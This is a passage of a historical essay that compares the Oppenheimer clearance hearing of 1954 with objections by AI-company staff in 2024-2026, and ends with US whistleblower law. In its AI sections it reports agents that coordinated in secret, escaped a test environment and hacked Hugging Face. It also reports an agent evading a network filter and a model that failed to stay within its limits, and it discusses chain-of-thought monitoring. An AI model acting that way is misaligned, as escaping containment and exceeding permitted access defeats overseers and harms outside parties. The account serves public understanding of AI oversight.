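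- He persuaded other scientists not to work on it, and the opposition he led "definitely slowed down its development".

In the first accusation, Nichols described advice that the AEC had asked for, whereas an employer can fairly complain about an official who secretly obstructs a program after the president has approved it. Half of the first accusation also fits badly with the committee's report, which Nichols quoted in the same paragraph as giving the weapon a better than even chance. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted the letter, asked to leave the case in February and later resigned.

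### How the AEC ran the hearing

Oppenheimer could have let the charges stand and lost his clearance without a hearing. In his reply of 4 March 1954, *Robert Oppenheimer's Letter Replying to Charges Against Him*, he wrote that he had no wish to keep an advisory post if nobody needed his advice, but would not accept that he was unfit for public service.

The hearing ran from 12 April to 6 May 1954 before a board of three: Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army; Thomas Morgan, an industrialist; and Ward Evans, a chemist. It was formally an inquiry, so Oppenheimer did not have the protections of a criminal trial. He did have four lawyers, who could call witnesses and cross-examine the AEC's witnesses. The commissioners later cited these rights as proof that the hearing had been fair.

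Much of what made the hearing unjust happened out of Oppenheimer's sight. According to the online history, Strauss chose the board's members largely because he expected them to rule against Oppenheimer. Strauss also hired a combative trial lawyer, Roger Robb, who spent a week with the board before the hearing, going through the FBI's files while Oppenheimer's lawyers were kept away. The board read roughly 3,000 pages of files and heard about the same amount of testimony.

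The AEC repeatedly refused documents to Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's chief lawyer, saying they were secret. Robb then had some of them declassified during the hearing to confront witnesses with them. Someone questioned about a ten-year-old conversation without seeing the record will make mistakes, and Garrison complained that lapses of memory could look like dishonesty.

Nichols had a partial defense, because Garrison had decided in February not to apply for a clearance and changed his mind only on 26 March, which Nichols said was too late. But Robb had received his clearance in eight days, and Garrison asked seventeen days before the hearing opened. Even with a clearance, Garrison would not automatically have received the FBI's reports. If the AEC could declassify a paper in time for Robb to read it aloud, it could also have done so a week earlier for Oppenheimer's lawyers.

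The FBI also tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers. According to the historian Priscilla McMillan, quoted in the online history, at least 273 reports from these taps went to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss later thanked the FBI for the reports, writing that the AEC had known beforehand what moves Oppenheimer was considering. No procedure could have made the hearing fair, because the defense could not plan in private and Strauss was going to vote on the result.

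### Groves and Teller

Forty people testified, 32 for the defense and eight for the other side. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) tallied the testimony of the 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife. Only Borden called him disloyal. Thirty said he was not a security risk, five said he was, and nobody asked the other three directly.

General Groves's testimony helped Oppenheimer until the end. Groves said that he would choose Oppenheimer again to run Los Alamos, and that he would be "amazed" if Oppenheimer ever knowingly did anything disloyal. Then Robb asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer now. Groves asked to read the Atomic Energy Act, which required the AEC to determine that a person's access would not endanger the country. He took this to mean that any realistic danger, even one of 5 or 10 percent, was enough to deny clearance, and that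 past services were irrelevant. He said that on that reading he would not clear Oppenheimer.

Groves said openly that his answer rested on the wording of the law and on old associations he had known about in 1943. He added that he knew almost nothing of Oppenheimer's conduct after the war except what he read in the papers. His standard also works against anyone with a suspect past, much like his reasoning about Szilard's mail. If good conduct cannot count in a person's favor, eleven years of keeping secrets could not help Oppenheimer.

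Teller, whom Oppenheimer had once advised against circulating Szilard's petition, testified that he believed Oppenheimer was loyal. But he had found many of Oppenheimer's actions hard to understand, and *The Oppenheimer Affair* quotes him as saying he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray pressed him, Teller said he saw no reason to deny clearance if the question was about intent, but that it would be wiser not to grant it if the question was about Oppenheimer's wisdom and judgment since 1945.

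Teller and Oppenheimer had disagreed since 1945, mainly about the hydrogen bomb, so Teller came close to saying that Oppenheimer should lose his clearance for giving bad advice. If the AEC distrusted Oppenheimer's judgment, it could have stopped consulting him without a hearing. Teller admitted to the board that he was "a little bit confused" about the issue.

### Six opinions in five weeks

| Who | Conclusion | On the hydrogen bomb |
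|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan, for the board, 27 May | Loyal and discreet, but deny clearance | Conduct disturbing enough to count against him |
| Evans, dissenting from the board, 27 May | Restore clearance | No evidence that he hindered the project |
| Nichols, to the commissioners, 12 June | Deny clearance | No sinister motive, but his testimony about it was not truthful enough |
| Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell, 29 June | Deny clearance, for defects of character and dangerous associations | He was entitled to his opinion |
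| Murray, separately, 29 June | Deny clearance, because he was disloyal by Murray's own definition | No ground for denial |
| Smyth, dissenting, 29 June | Restore clearance | Nothing that justified denial |

The board voted 2 to 1 and the commissioners 4 to 1. Between them they produced four different reasons for the same result.

Gray and Morgan rejected the accusation that Oppenheimer had openly opposed the project or refused to cooperate after Truman's decision, but they held his lack of enthusiasm against him. In their view, "if Dr. Oppenheimer had enthusiastically supported the thermonuclear program", whether "before or after the determination of national policy", the project would have gone ahead "with considerably more vigor". Before that determination, the AEC was asking him whether to build the bomb, so he could have satisfied Gray and Morgan only by saying yes.

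They also blamed him for keeping quiet. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes their finding that scientists knew of his opposition, that he "did not make it known that he had abandoned these views", and that this discouraged recruits. An adviser who lost the argument and then got on with his work would fail this test unless he also told his colleagues that he had changed his mind, whether or not he had.

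Oppenheimer's attitude to the hydrogen bomb project was one of four considerations that the board called controlling. The others were a serious disregard for security rules, a susceptibility to influence, and a lack of candor in some of his testimony. The majority wrote that nobody should be tried for their opinions, but that his attitude to the project made them doubt whether he should take part in future ones.

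Evans pointed out that the AEC had most of the same information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. He thought refusing to clear him now would be "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country."

After an outcry over the word "enthusiastically", Nichols changed his case against Oppenheimer. He told the commissioners that his recommendation was based mainly on Oppenheimer's truthfulness and did not depend on his opinions. He argued that the story Oppenheimer told in 1943 was probably true and that Oppenheimer was lying in 1954, which would have been perjury. Garrison had no chance to answer, because the AEC did not show him the recommendation until it published the final decision. The commissioners had also refused to hear Garrison in person, although they accepted a written brief.

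The Atomic Energy Commission's majority opinion (1954) stated that neither the commission nor the board had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb. This is plainly untrue of the board, since two of its three members had made his conduct on the bomb a controlling consideration. It may be true of the commissioners, but they still included the debate among their six examples of his bad character. Oppenheimer had told the board that his committee was "surprisingly unanimous". Robb then produced a letter, written two weeks before the committee met, in which Seaborg deplored the effort but could not conclude that the country should not make it. Oppenheimer had received the letter and left it out of the committee's report.

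Oppenheimer's failure to pass on Seaborg's dissent in 1949 was a real fault, and an odd one for someone in his position. The Scientific Panel of 1945 had at least told the government that its colleagues disagreed. Like Compton before him, Oppenheimer was the intermediary between a dissenting scientist and the people who had to decide. But the omission is weak evidence of bad character, because the committee's cover letter said openly that Seaborg was away.

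Thomas Murray called Oppenheimer disloyal, but he was clearer than the other three commissioners in the majority about how to treat mistaken advice. He wrote that it would be "unwise, unjust, and dangerous" to let errors of judgment become grounds for attacking a person's loyalty, character or status.

Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, thought that character and associations mattered only if they made someone more likely to give away secrets. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) described the security system as "nothing to worship" and agreed with the board that Oppenheimer was completely loyal. He called the Chevalier incident reprehensible but noted that years of surveillance had found no leaks.

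Oppenheimer's clearance would have expired at the end of June anyway, a day after the decision. In a passage that Time printed, one commissioner explained why the AEC did not simply let it lapse. While Oppenheimer had his clearance, Los Alamos had kept sending him its most secret reports and other scientists had consulted him. The commissioner thought the AEC had to decide whether this could resume, and that letting the clearance expire would only postpone the problem.

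### Was he punished for his advice?

The best evidence that he was comes from what the government already knew. The AEC had cleared him unanimously in 1947. Gordon Dean, its chairman in 1950, reviewed the file again and had no doubt about his loyalty at the end. Walter Whitman, who reviewed him for a Defense Department board in 1953, testified that, as far as he could remember, the file had contained everything in the letter of charges except the item on the hydrogen bomb. Apart from the president and the rule, the main change between these reviews and the hearing was that Oppenheimer had opposed a weapon that Strauss, Borden and the Air Force wanted.

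Seven other members of Oppenheimer's committee joined him in advising against the hydrogen bomb in October 1949, and two of them called it evil. None of the seven lost his clearance over it, and Rabi, one of the two, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman in 1952. This is the best evidence against the view that Oppenheimer lost his clearance because of his advice. Opposing the bomb was not enough to ruin an adviser who had no Communist friends and had not lied to a security officer.

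The historian Wellerstein calls the affair a sham and a political character assassination in *Oppenheimer: Vacated but not Vindicated* (2022), but he finds it very hard to say that Oppenheimer met the standard for a nuclear clearance in 1954. Oppenheimer admitted lying repeatedly about Chevalier, and when Robb asked him why, he could only say, "Because I was an idiot." While running Los Alamos, he had spent a night with a former fiancée who had been a Communist, and he told the board that he did not think this was bad security. He had also seen Chevalier in Paris in December 1953. Wellerstein thinks that a board that followed every rule would probably have reached the same result, and that a laboratory director with a similar record would worry people today.

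Both readings can be right, because they answer different questions. Oppenheimer's old lies and friendships gave the AEC grounds to deny him clearance that it could defend under the 1953 order, but they do not explain why it reopened a case that several officials had closed. His advice, the enemies it made, and Eisenhower's fear of McCarthy explain that better. Oppenheimer would probably have kept his clearance if he had supported the hydrogen bomb, or if he had opposed it with a clean past.

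The transcript, 992 pages of small print, supports only part of this. It is excellent evidence of what people admitted and what reasons they gave, and it can also correct the rulings. The commissioners wrote that Oppenheimer had sworn that his 1943 story was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies", but Robb had used those words and Oppenheimer had answered "Right." On the hydrogen bomb, Robb asked whether the annex Oppenheimer had signed opposed the weapon at any time. According to Time, Oppenheimer said that the annex opposed it only at that time. The annex says "never" in one sentence and "until the present climate of world opinion changes" in the next, so both men had some basis for their reading.

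The hearing transcript does not show why Strauss wanted the hearing, since he did not testify and Robb asked the questions. The evidence about his motives comes from FBI files, letters and Eisenhower's diary, which historians read years later. Even with these sources, historians cannot tell how much he was driven by dislike of Oppenheimer's advice, by his humiliation in 1949, or by a sincere belief that Oppenheimer was dangerous. Gray and Morgan's motives require less guesswork because they included the hydrogen bomb in their stated reasons.

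The AEC had promised every witness that it would not publish the testimony, but it published it on 15 June, two weeks before the final vote, with a list of passages that made Oppenheimer look bad. Trilling had assumed that only left-leaning scientists shared Oppenheimer's view of the hydrogen bomb. After reading the testimony, she wrote in *The Oppenheimer Case* (1954) that people of very different politics had supported every one of his reasons, and that neither pacifism nor sympathy for the Soviet Union explained them.

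### The order of December 2022

On 16 December 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, whose department succeeded the AEC, vacated the 1954 decision. In *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the AEC had used a flawed process that broke its own regulations. In the order, she found that the AEC had failed to follow its rules and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding."

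Granholm did not rule on the merits of the case, so she did not find that the charges were false, that Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance, or that lying to a security officer is acceptable. Wellerstein calls this a safe way to overturn the judgment, because the department avoided setting a precedent for current clearance applicants. In a comment on his article, Will Thomas adds that the order refers to political motives behind the case, and that nearly half the Senate and every living former director of Los Alamos had asked for a review.

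The Energy Department's 2022 order vacating the 1954 decision against Oppenheimer is good evidence that the hearing was unfair, and it officially confirms what historians had already documented. It does not establish whether a fair hearing would have ended differently. It came 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, too late to reassure the scientists who were advising the government in 1954.

### Whether other scientists fell silent

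Many scientists predicted that the case would frighten advisers. The Council of the American Physical Society warned on 12 June 1954 that someone who feared for his position might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid". Garrison asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a board might later judge him on his enthusiasm for an official program. Vannevar Bush wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that stifling opinions could wreck science faster than it could wreck any other free activity. A group of scientists at the University of Illinois joked that physicists would soon be charged with having associated with Dr. Robert Oppenheimer.

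These forecasts came from people who wanted the AEC to reverse its decision, and the protests are evidence that the decision did not immediately deter scientists from speaking out. At Los Alamos, 282 people signed a petition to Eisenhower in one day, and the total reached 492, more than half of the laboratory's scientific staff. Nobody there had signed Szilard's petition in 1945. Another 214 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to the AEC. Most of the protesters worked for the AEC's laboratories and needed clearances to keep their jobs.

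But they were defending a famous colleague alongside many others, which is much safer than being the only person in a committee room to oppose a weapon. The fear Garrison described would affect people who had to object alone, and it would be very hard to detect, because if a consultant in 1955 softened a paragraph because he remembered Oppenheimer, his report would look like any other.

A few individual cases suggest that the hearing discouraged dissent. Wellerstein's friend Ed Friedman tried to organize a protest as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1954, and his professors told him to keep his head down to avoid political trouble. This is one man's memory, many decades old, but the advice suggests that the professors themselves were cautious. The clearest effect was on Oppenheimer. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton but largely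 withdrew from public debate about nuclear weapons, even though losing his clearance might have freed him to speak.

Others kept arguing in public. In 1957 and 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures on a petition to end nuclear tests, though most of the signers had no clearance to lose. In 1959 Eisenhower nominated Strauss as Secretary of Commerce, and several scientists told the Senate that he had used the AEC's security system to get rid of people who disagreed with him. Strauss asked for confidential derogatory information about one of them, the physicist David Inglis, and then denied it under oath. The Senate rejected his nomination 49 to 46.

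## Objections by staff at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Most of the Los Alamos scientists who signed in support of Oppenheimer in 1954 needed a security clearance to keep their jobs, but most researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not. They can quit, publish their reasons, talk to reporters and take a job with a competitor. Those who describe their concerns risk their jobs and their shares in the company, but they are very unlikely to be charged with espionage.

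The public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They leave out employees who had no reason to go public because their managers fixed the problem, and employees who were too frightened to speak. The cases can show how companies respond once an objection becomes public, but not how often internal warnings succeed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and "A Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign, although he said this put most of his family's wealth at risk. Security officers had set Joseph Rotblat a similar condition of silence in 1944. OpenAI dropped the terms soon after the report, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed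 and had not known about them.

On 4 June thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The only person who gave his name while still working at one of the companies was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

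1. No agreement forbids criticism about risks, and no company retaliates by holding back benefits that an employee has already earned.
2. Staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. Staff can also raise them in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

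Their reasoning was close to Szilard's in July 1945. The companies knew things about their systems that the public and the government did not, so employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers did not involve breaking the law.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signers agreed that staff should first use an internal process once an adequate one existed, but they did not say who would judge whether it was adequate or had failed. An employee with poor judgment could decide that the process had failed as soon as his manager disagreed.

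Few changes can be traced to the letter. OpenAI had already given up the exit terms because of the press report. It had also set up a Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, but VentureBeat noted that many of the committee's members sat on the company's board, and the signers had wanted an independent body. In September one signer, William Saunders, told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He attached the letter to his testimony (Saunders 2024) and backed a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley for independent oversight, which Congress did not enact.

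### A petition that the executives signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They also wrote that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

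Earlier that month, about 700 AI agents built by OpenAI had coordinated in secret, broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the launch-day list, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total passed 1,300 within a week. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The nearest equivalent in 1945 would be Szilard's petition if Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton had signed it. The statement is therefore hard to call dissent, although nearly a quarter of the launch-day signers withheld their names even with such senior people on the list.

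The signers could agree because they asked for so little. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, who supported the letter and would have gone further, pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination and were not asking anyone to change pace now. Some signers wanted more, and as with Szilard's final text, the soft wording concealed how strongly they felt. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment comparing the situation to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that "we must coordinate to slow down the race."

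Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement the day it came out. In posts quoted in CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools, and OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Neither company promised to change anything in the meantime.

Others soon described the request as broader than it was. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the signers had called for an international effort to slow AI down, much as Compton had told the Army that Szilard's first petition called for a ban. In a release from his office, *STATEMENT* (2026), Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the signers' statement in support of mandatory rules, which they had not mentioned. Anyone could quickly check these descriptions against the original, whereas in July 1945 only the few officials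 who handled the Army's packet could check Compton's.

The signers had addressed the government, and its response was mixed. Altman was due to meet senior White House officials that week. By 7 August the White House and the companies were working on a new process for advanced models, but many of the details were confidential, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. According to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press, Vice President JD Vance was cautious and the Speaker of the House largely deferred to the White House.

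In late September, Trump and the companies signed a voluntary accord that largely leaves the companies to police themselves. Reuters reported the same month that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue is a step toward the international effort the signers wanted, but the two governments had their own reasons for agreeing to it, and it is still far from producing working tools for pacing research.

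In November the government's own specialists also came under pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at a Commerce Department center for AI safety, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office and were doing so. The article does not describe anyone overruling a technical finding. But a government AGI program would probably rely on such a center for safety checks, so it matters whether the center's staff can give unwelcome results to someone other than the people who want the program to go faster.

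### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining rather than safety, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. Indulgexpress printed his posts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

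He had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on the *Wall Street Journal*, says he found the company's efforts sincere but had come to believe that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. He said many people at OpenAI had not taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but thought they had to build the systems first because nobody else would act responsibly.

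This criticism is more useful than an accusation of bad faith. If Coxon is right, better internal channels would not have helped him, because the managers receiving his complaint already agreed with it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment science), publicly replied that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He said that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not on track to have one, according to Insider.gr's *Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους*. He did not conclude that Anthropic should stop. No senior figure in the Manhattan Project answered Szilard so frankly.

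Days later Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk said that AI development needed to slow down. Coxon probably led them to say so sooner, and certainly widened the audience for what they said, but he did not change their minds about the danger. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and Altman had spoken on 29 July of a "need" to slow, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had alarmed Coxon himself with its report on the Hugging Face attack.

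David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major products, resigned at the start of October after three and a half years at the company. He objected to its practice of releasing systems, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures, which is the method he was criticizing.

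### Testimony in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council questioned former and current staff of AI companies, in what it had announced as the first public testimony under oath since the recent incidents. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the Council threatened to subpoena them. Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Ya Libnan reported these details in *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026).

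Coxon testified that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slower pace. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in response to a question about competition with China that AI with the wrong goals would be everyone's adversary. All three had already left their companies. The current employees who testified, including Logan Graham of Anthropic, did so as representatives of their companies. Graham heads the team that looks for dangerous abilities in Anthropic's models.

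Menin asked the four companies to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know, and that it made no difference whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

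That is a little harsh, since Compton had taken nearly the same position on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But Compton had a calculation to support his position, and Dwyer gave the Council no comparable argument that OpenAI's current models met her standard.

A city council has little power over companies that operate worldwide. One bill it was considering would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when an AI company breaks the law. The bill would not help someone worried about a danger that is legal, which was the gap the 2024 signers had complained about.

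### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Coxon and Robinson chose when to leave, but in the week before the New York hearing, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had been raising concerns inside the company.

Their main worry was losing the ability to read a model's reasoning. Since late 2024, OpenAI's models have worked through hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Staff can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not. OpenAI's researchers used them to work out what the agents had done at Hugging Face. New designs might let models reason for longer while writing less down.

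The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the *Wall Street Journal*. In it, Balesni says he sent a proposal against such designs to an internal chat group that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The proposal came from Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar one, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack and had complained that METR would not get enough access.

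On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

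The two sides disagree about the reason:

- **OpenAI** said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. Its full statement appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.
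- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints his post.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and denied giving away any secrets.
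- **Wang** said that OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and had reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake.

OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement. This counts in the company's favor, since criticism alone was evidently not a firing offense. A company investigating a leak will also naturally be suspicious of disappearing messages sent to an outsider on an unapproved app. But Korbak points out that such messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley, and a spokeswoman weakened the stated case against Wang by saying that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

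The OpenAI researchers were worried about the design of models, which made a clash more likely because companies withhold that kind of information even from their auditors. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, it still excluded the designs of its models because they might leak. Anyone who wants outside advice about a dangerous design has to discuss something close to a trade secret, and the employer can then honestly call the conversation a security matter, as the Army could with Szilard's petition at Oak Ridge.

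On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's safety committee and two other advisory bodies, asking the company to keep working with outside assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. The company's research leaders published a reply the next day. They agreed that keeping models readable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and said they were finalizing contracts with outside assessors. They did not rule out the designs Balesni had argued against.

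Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in the claim, and no survey backs it up. It is plausible, though, because staff who do not know which conversation ended three careers cannot tell which conversations are safe.

### A petition against a Pentagon contract

Turner had left Google DeepMind in July over military work. Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon that, in his view, set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He won support from more than 250 employees for a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). When Google kept the deal, he wrote that he "couldn't stay at Google in good conscience".

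Google says it still opposes using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replies that these commitments are not binding. Google's assurance also leaves open what oversight is appropriate, and an engineer at the company may never learn what the military decides.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, and the company let it lapse. Turner's group was much smaller but went further in one respect. It offered management detailed terms under which the work could continue, and it still lost. One petition at one company is weak evidence, but of the cases here it most resembles a government AGI program, because the customer was the military and the objectors worried about how it would use the product.

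### How far each objection got

| Case | Submitted and delivered | Reported accurately | Answered on its merits | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Yes, in public | Yes | In part | Little beyond what OpenAI had already conceded |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Yes, to companies and government | Mostly, with some exaggeration | By the companies, yes. By the government, hardly | Not as asked |
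| Coxon's resignation | Yes, as he left | Yes | Yes, by Hubinger | Executives called for a slowdown, which they had partly done before |
| Balesni's proposal on readable models | Yes, to the chief scientist and a board member | No sign of distortion | Agreement in principle | No binding commitment known |
| Turner's counterproposal | Yes, to DeepMind's leaders | No sign of distortion | In part | No |

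The Chicago scientists had trouble getting their objections to the people who could act on them. At the AI companies, almost all objections reached someone who could decide, often within hours, and senior people frequently agreed with them, but the companies did not act on them. Executives usually cite competition as the reason, as did the July signers, so a leader's agreement may matter less than it appears to if he thinks a rival will go ahead anyway.

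### Why companies stopped work

None of these objections is known to have halted a training run or a release. Several did stop in 2026, for other reasons.

The government forced two of the stoppages. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune. OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted versions, after officials found the model had similar capabilities. Both happened before the July statement, so the government had already shown that it could slow a company down.

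Accidents caused other pauses. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models, which had broken into real organizations, and paused some riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the company then paused training and most other use of its most capable models with tools.

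Test results seem to have stopped one release. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This was a greater sacrifice than any the Manhattan Project made in response to a safety warning, since OpenAI gave up a product launch in the middle of a race. But the company had paused training after an escape only days before and was under investigation by Congress over the Hugging Face attack, and without those pressures the same results might not have stopped the release.

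Safety staff still had considerable influence on these decisions. They presumably designed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, and Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Staff had more effect when they measured what a model did than when they argued about where the industry was heading, and management could act more easily on a failed test than on a petition.

All of the companies' voluntary stoppages were over accidents, for which the companies could be blamed. Turner's concern was misuse by a customer, and the July signers were mainly worried about a race. Neither concern has yet led a company to pause training, even for a day.

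## Raising a concern inside a classified program today

Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and post his reasons online. A researcher with a security clearance can also resign, but she could face prosecution if she publishes the classified test results that made her leave. US law gives her official routes for raising a concern that the Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago did not have in 1945, including one to Congress. Her options depend on which agency runs the program and who employs her.

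### Which rules would apply

Congress has not written whistleblower rules for a government AGI program, so the program's staff would fall under laws written for other agencies. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a Congressional Research Service report (DeVine, 2022), explains that the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees but excludes those in the intelligence agencies. Intelligence staff have separate and generally weaker rules. These would apply to a program run by the National Security Agency, but not to one in most parts of the Energy Department. The president can also place a unit under the intelligence rules by determining that its main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

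The basic test is similar for both groups. The employee must reasonably believe that her information shows lawbreaking, bad management, serious waste of money, misuse of power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". For intelligence staff, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* bans reprisals for lawful reports to supervisors, the agency head, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence, and members of the congressional intelligence committees. It does not cover leaks to the press.

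One clause especially useful to safety staff protects a report even if the employee made it in the normal course of her duties. Without that clause, an agency could argue that when someone whose job is to find dangers reports one, the report is just part of her job and therefore unprotected.

For employees outside the intelligence agencies, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices* also protects some reports of classified information to Congress. It protects a report only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the information doesn't reveal intelligence sources or methods. A researcher at the Energy Department could therefore report a dangerous test result to a member of Congress, but she would have to leave out anything revealing how the government knew what a rival country was building.

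Companies build the leading AI models, so protections for contractors matter a great deal here. When Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, he argued that the official channels did not protect a contractor like him. DeVine notes that Congress gave intelligence contractors specific protection from reprisals only in January 2018. A company may not punish an employee merely because an agency official asks it to, but it still may if the official has the authority to order the punishment and the company has no choice about obeying.

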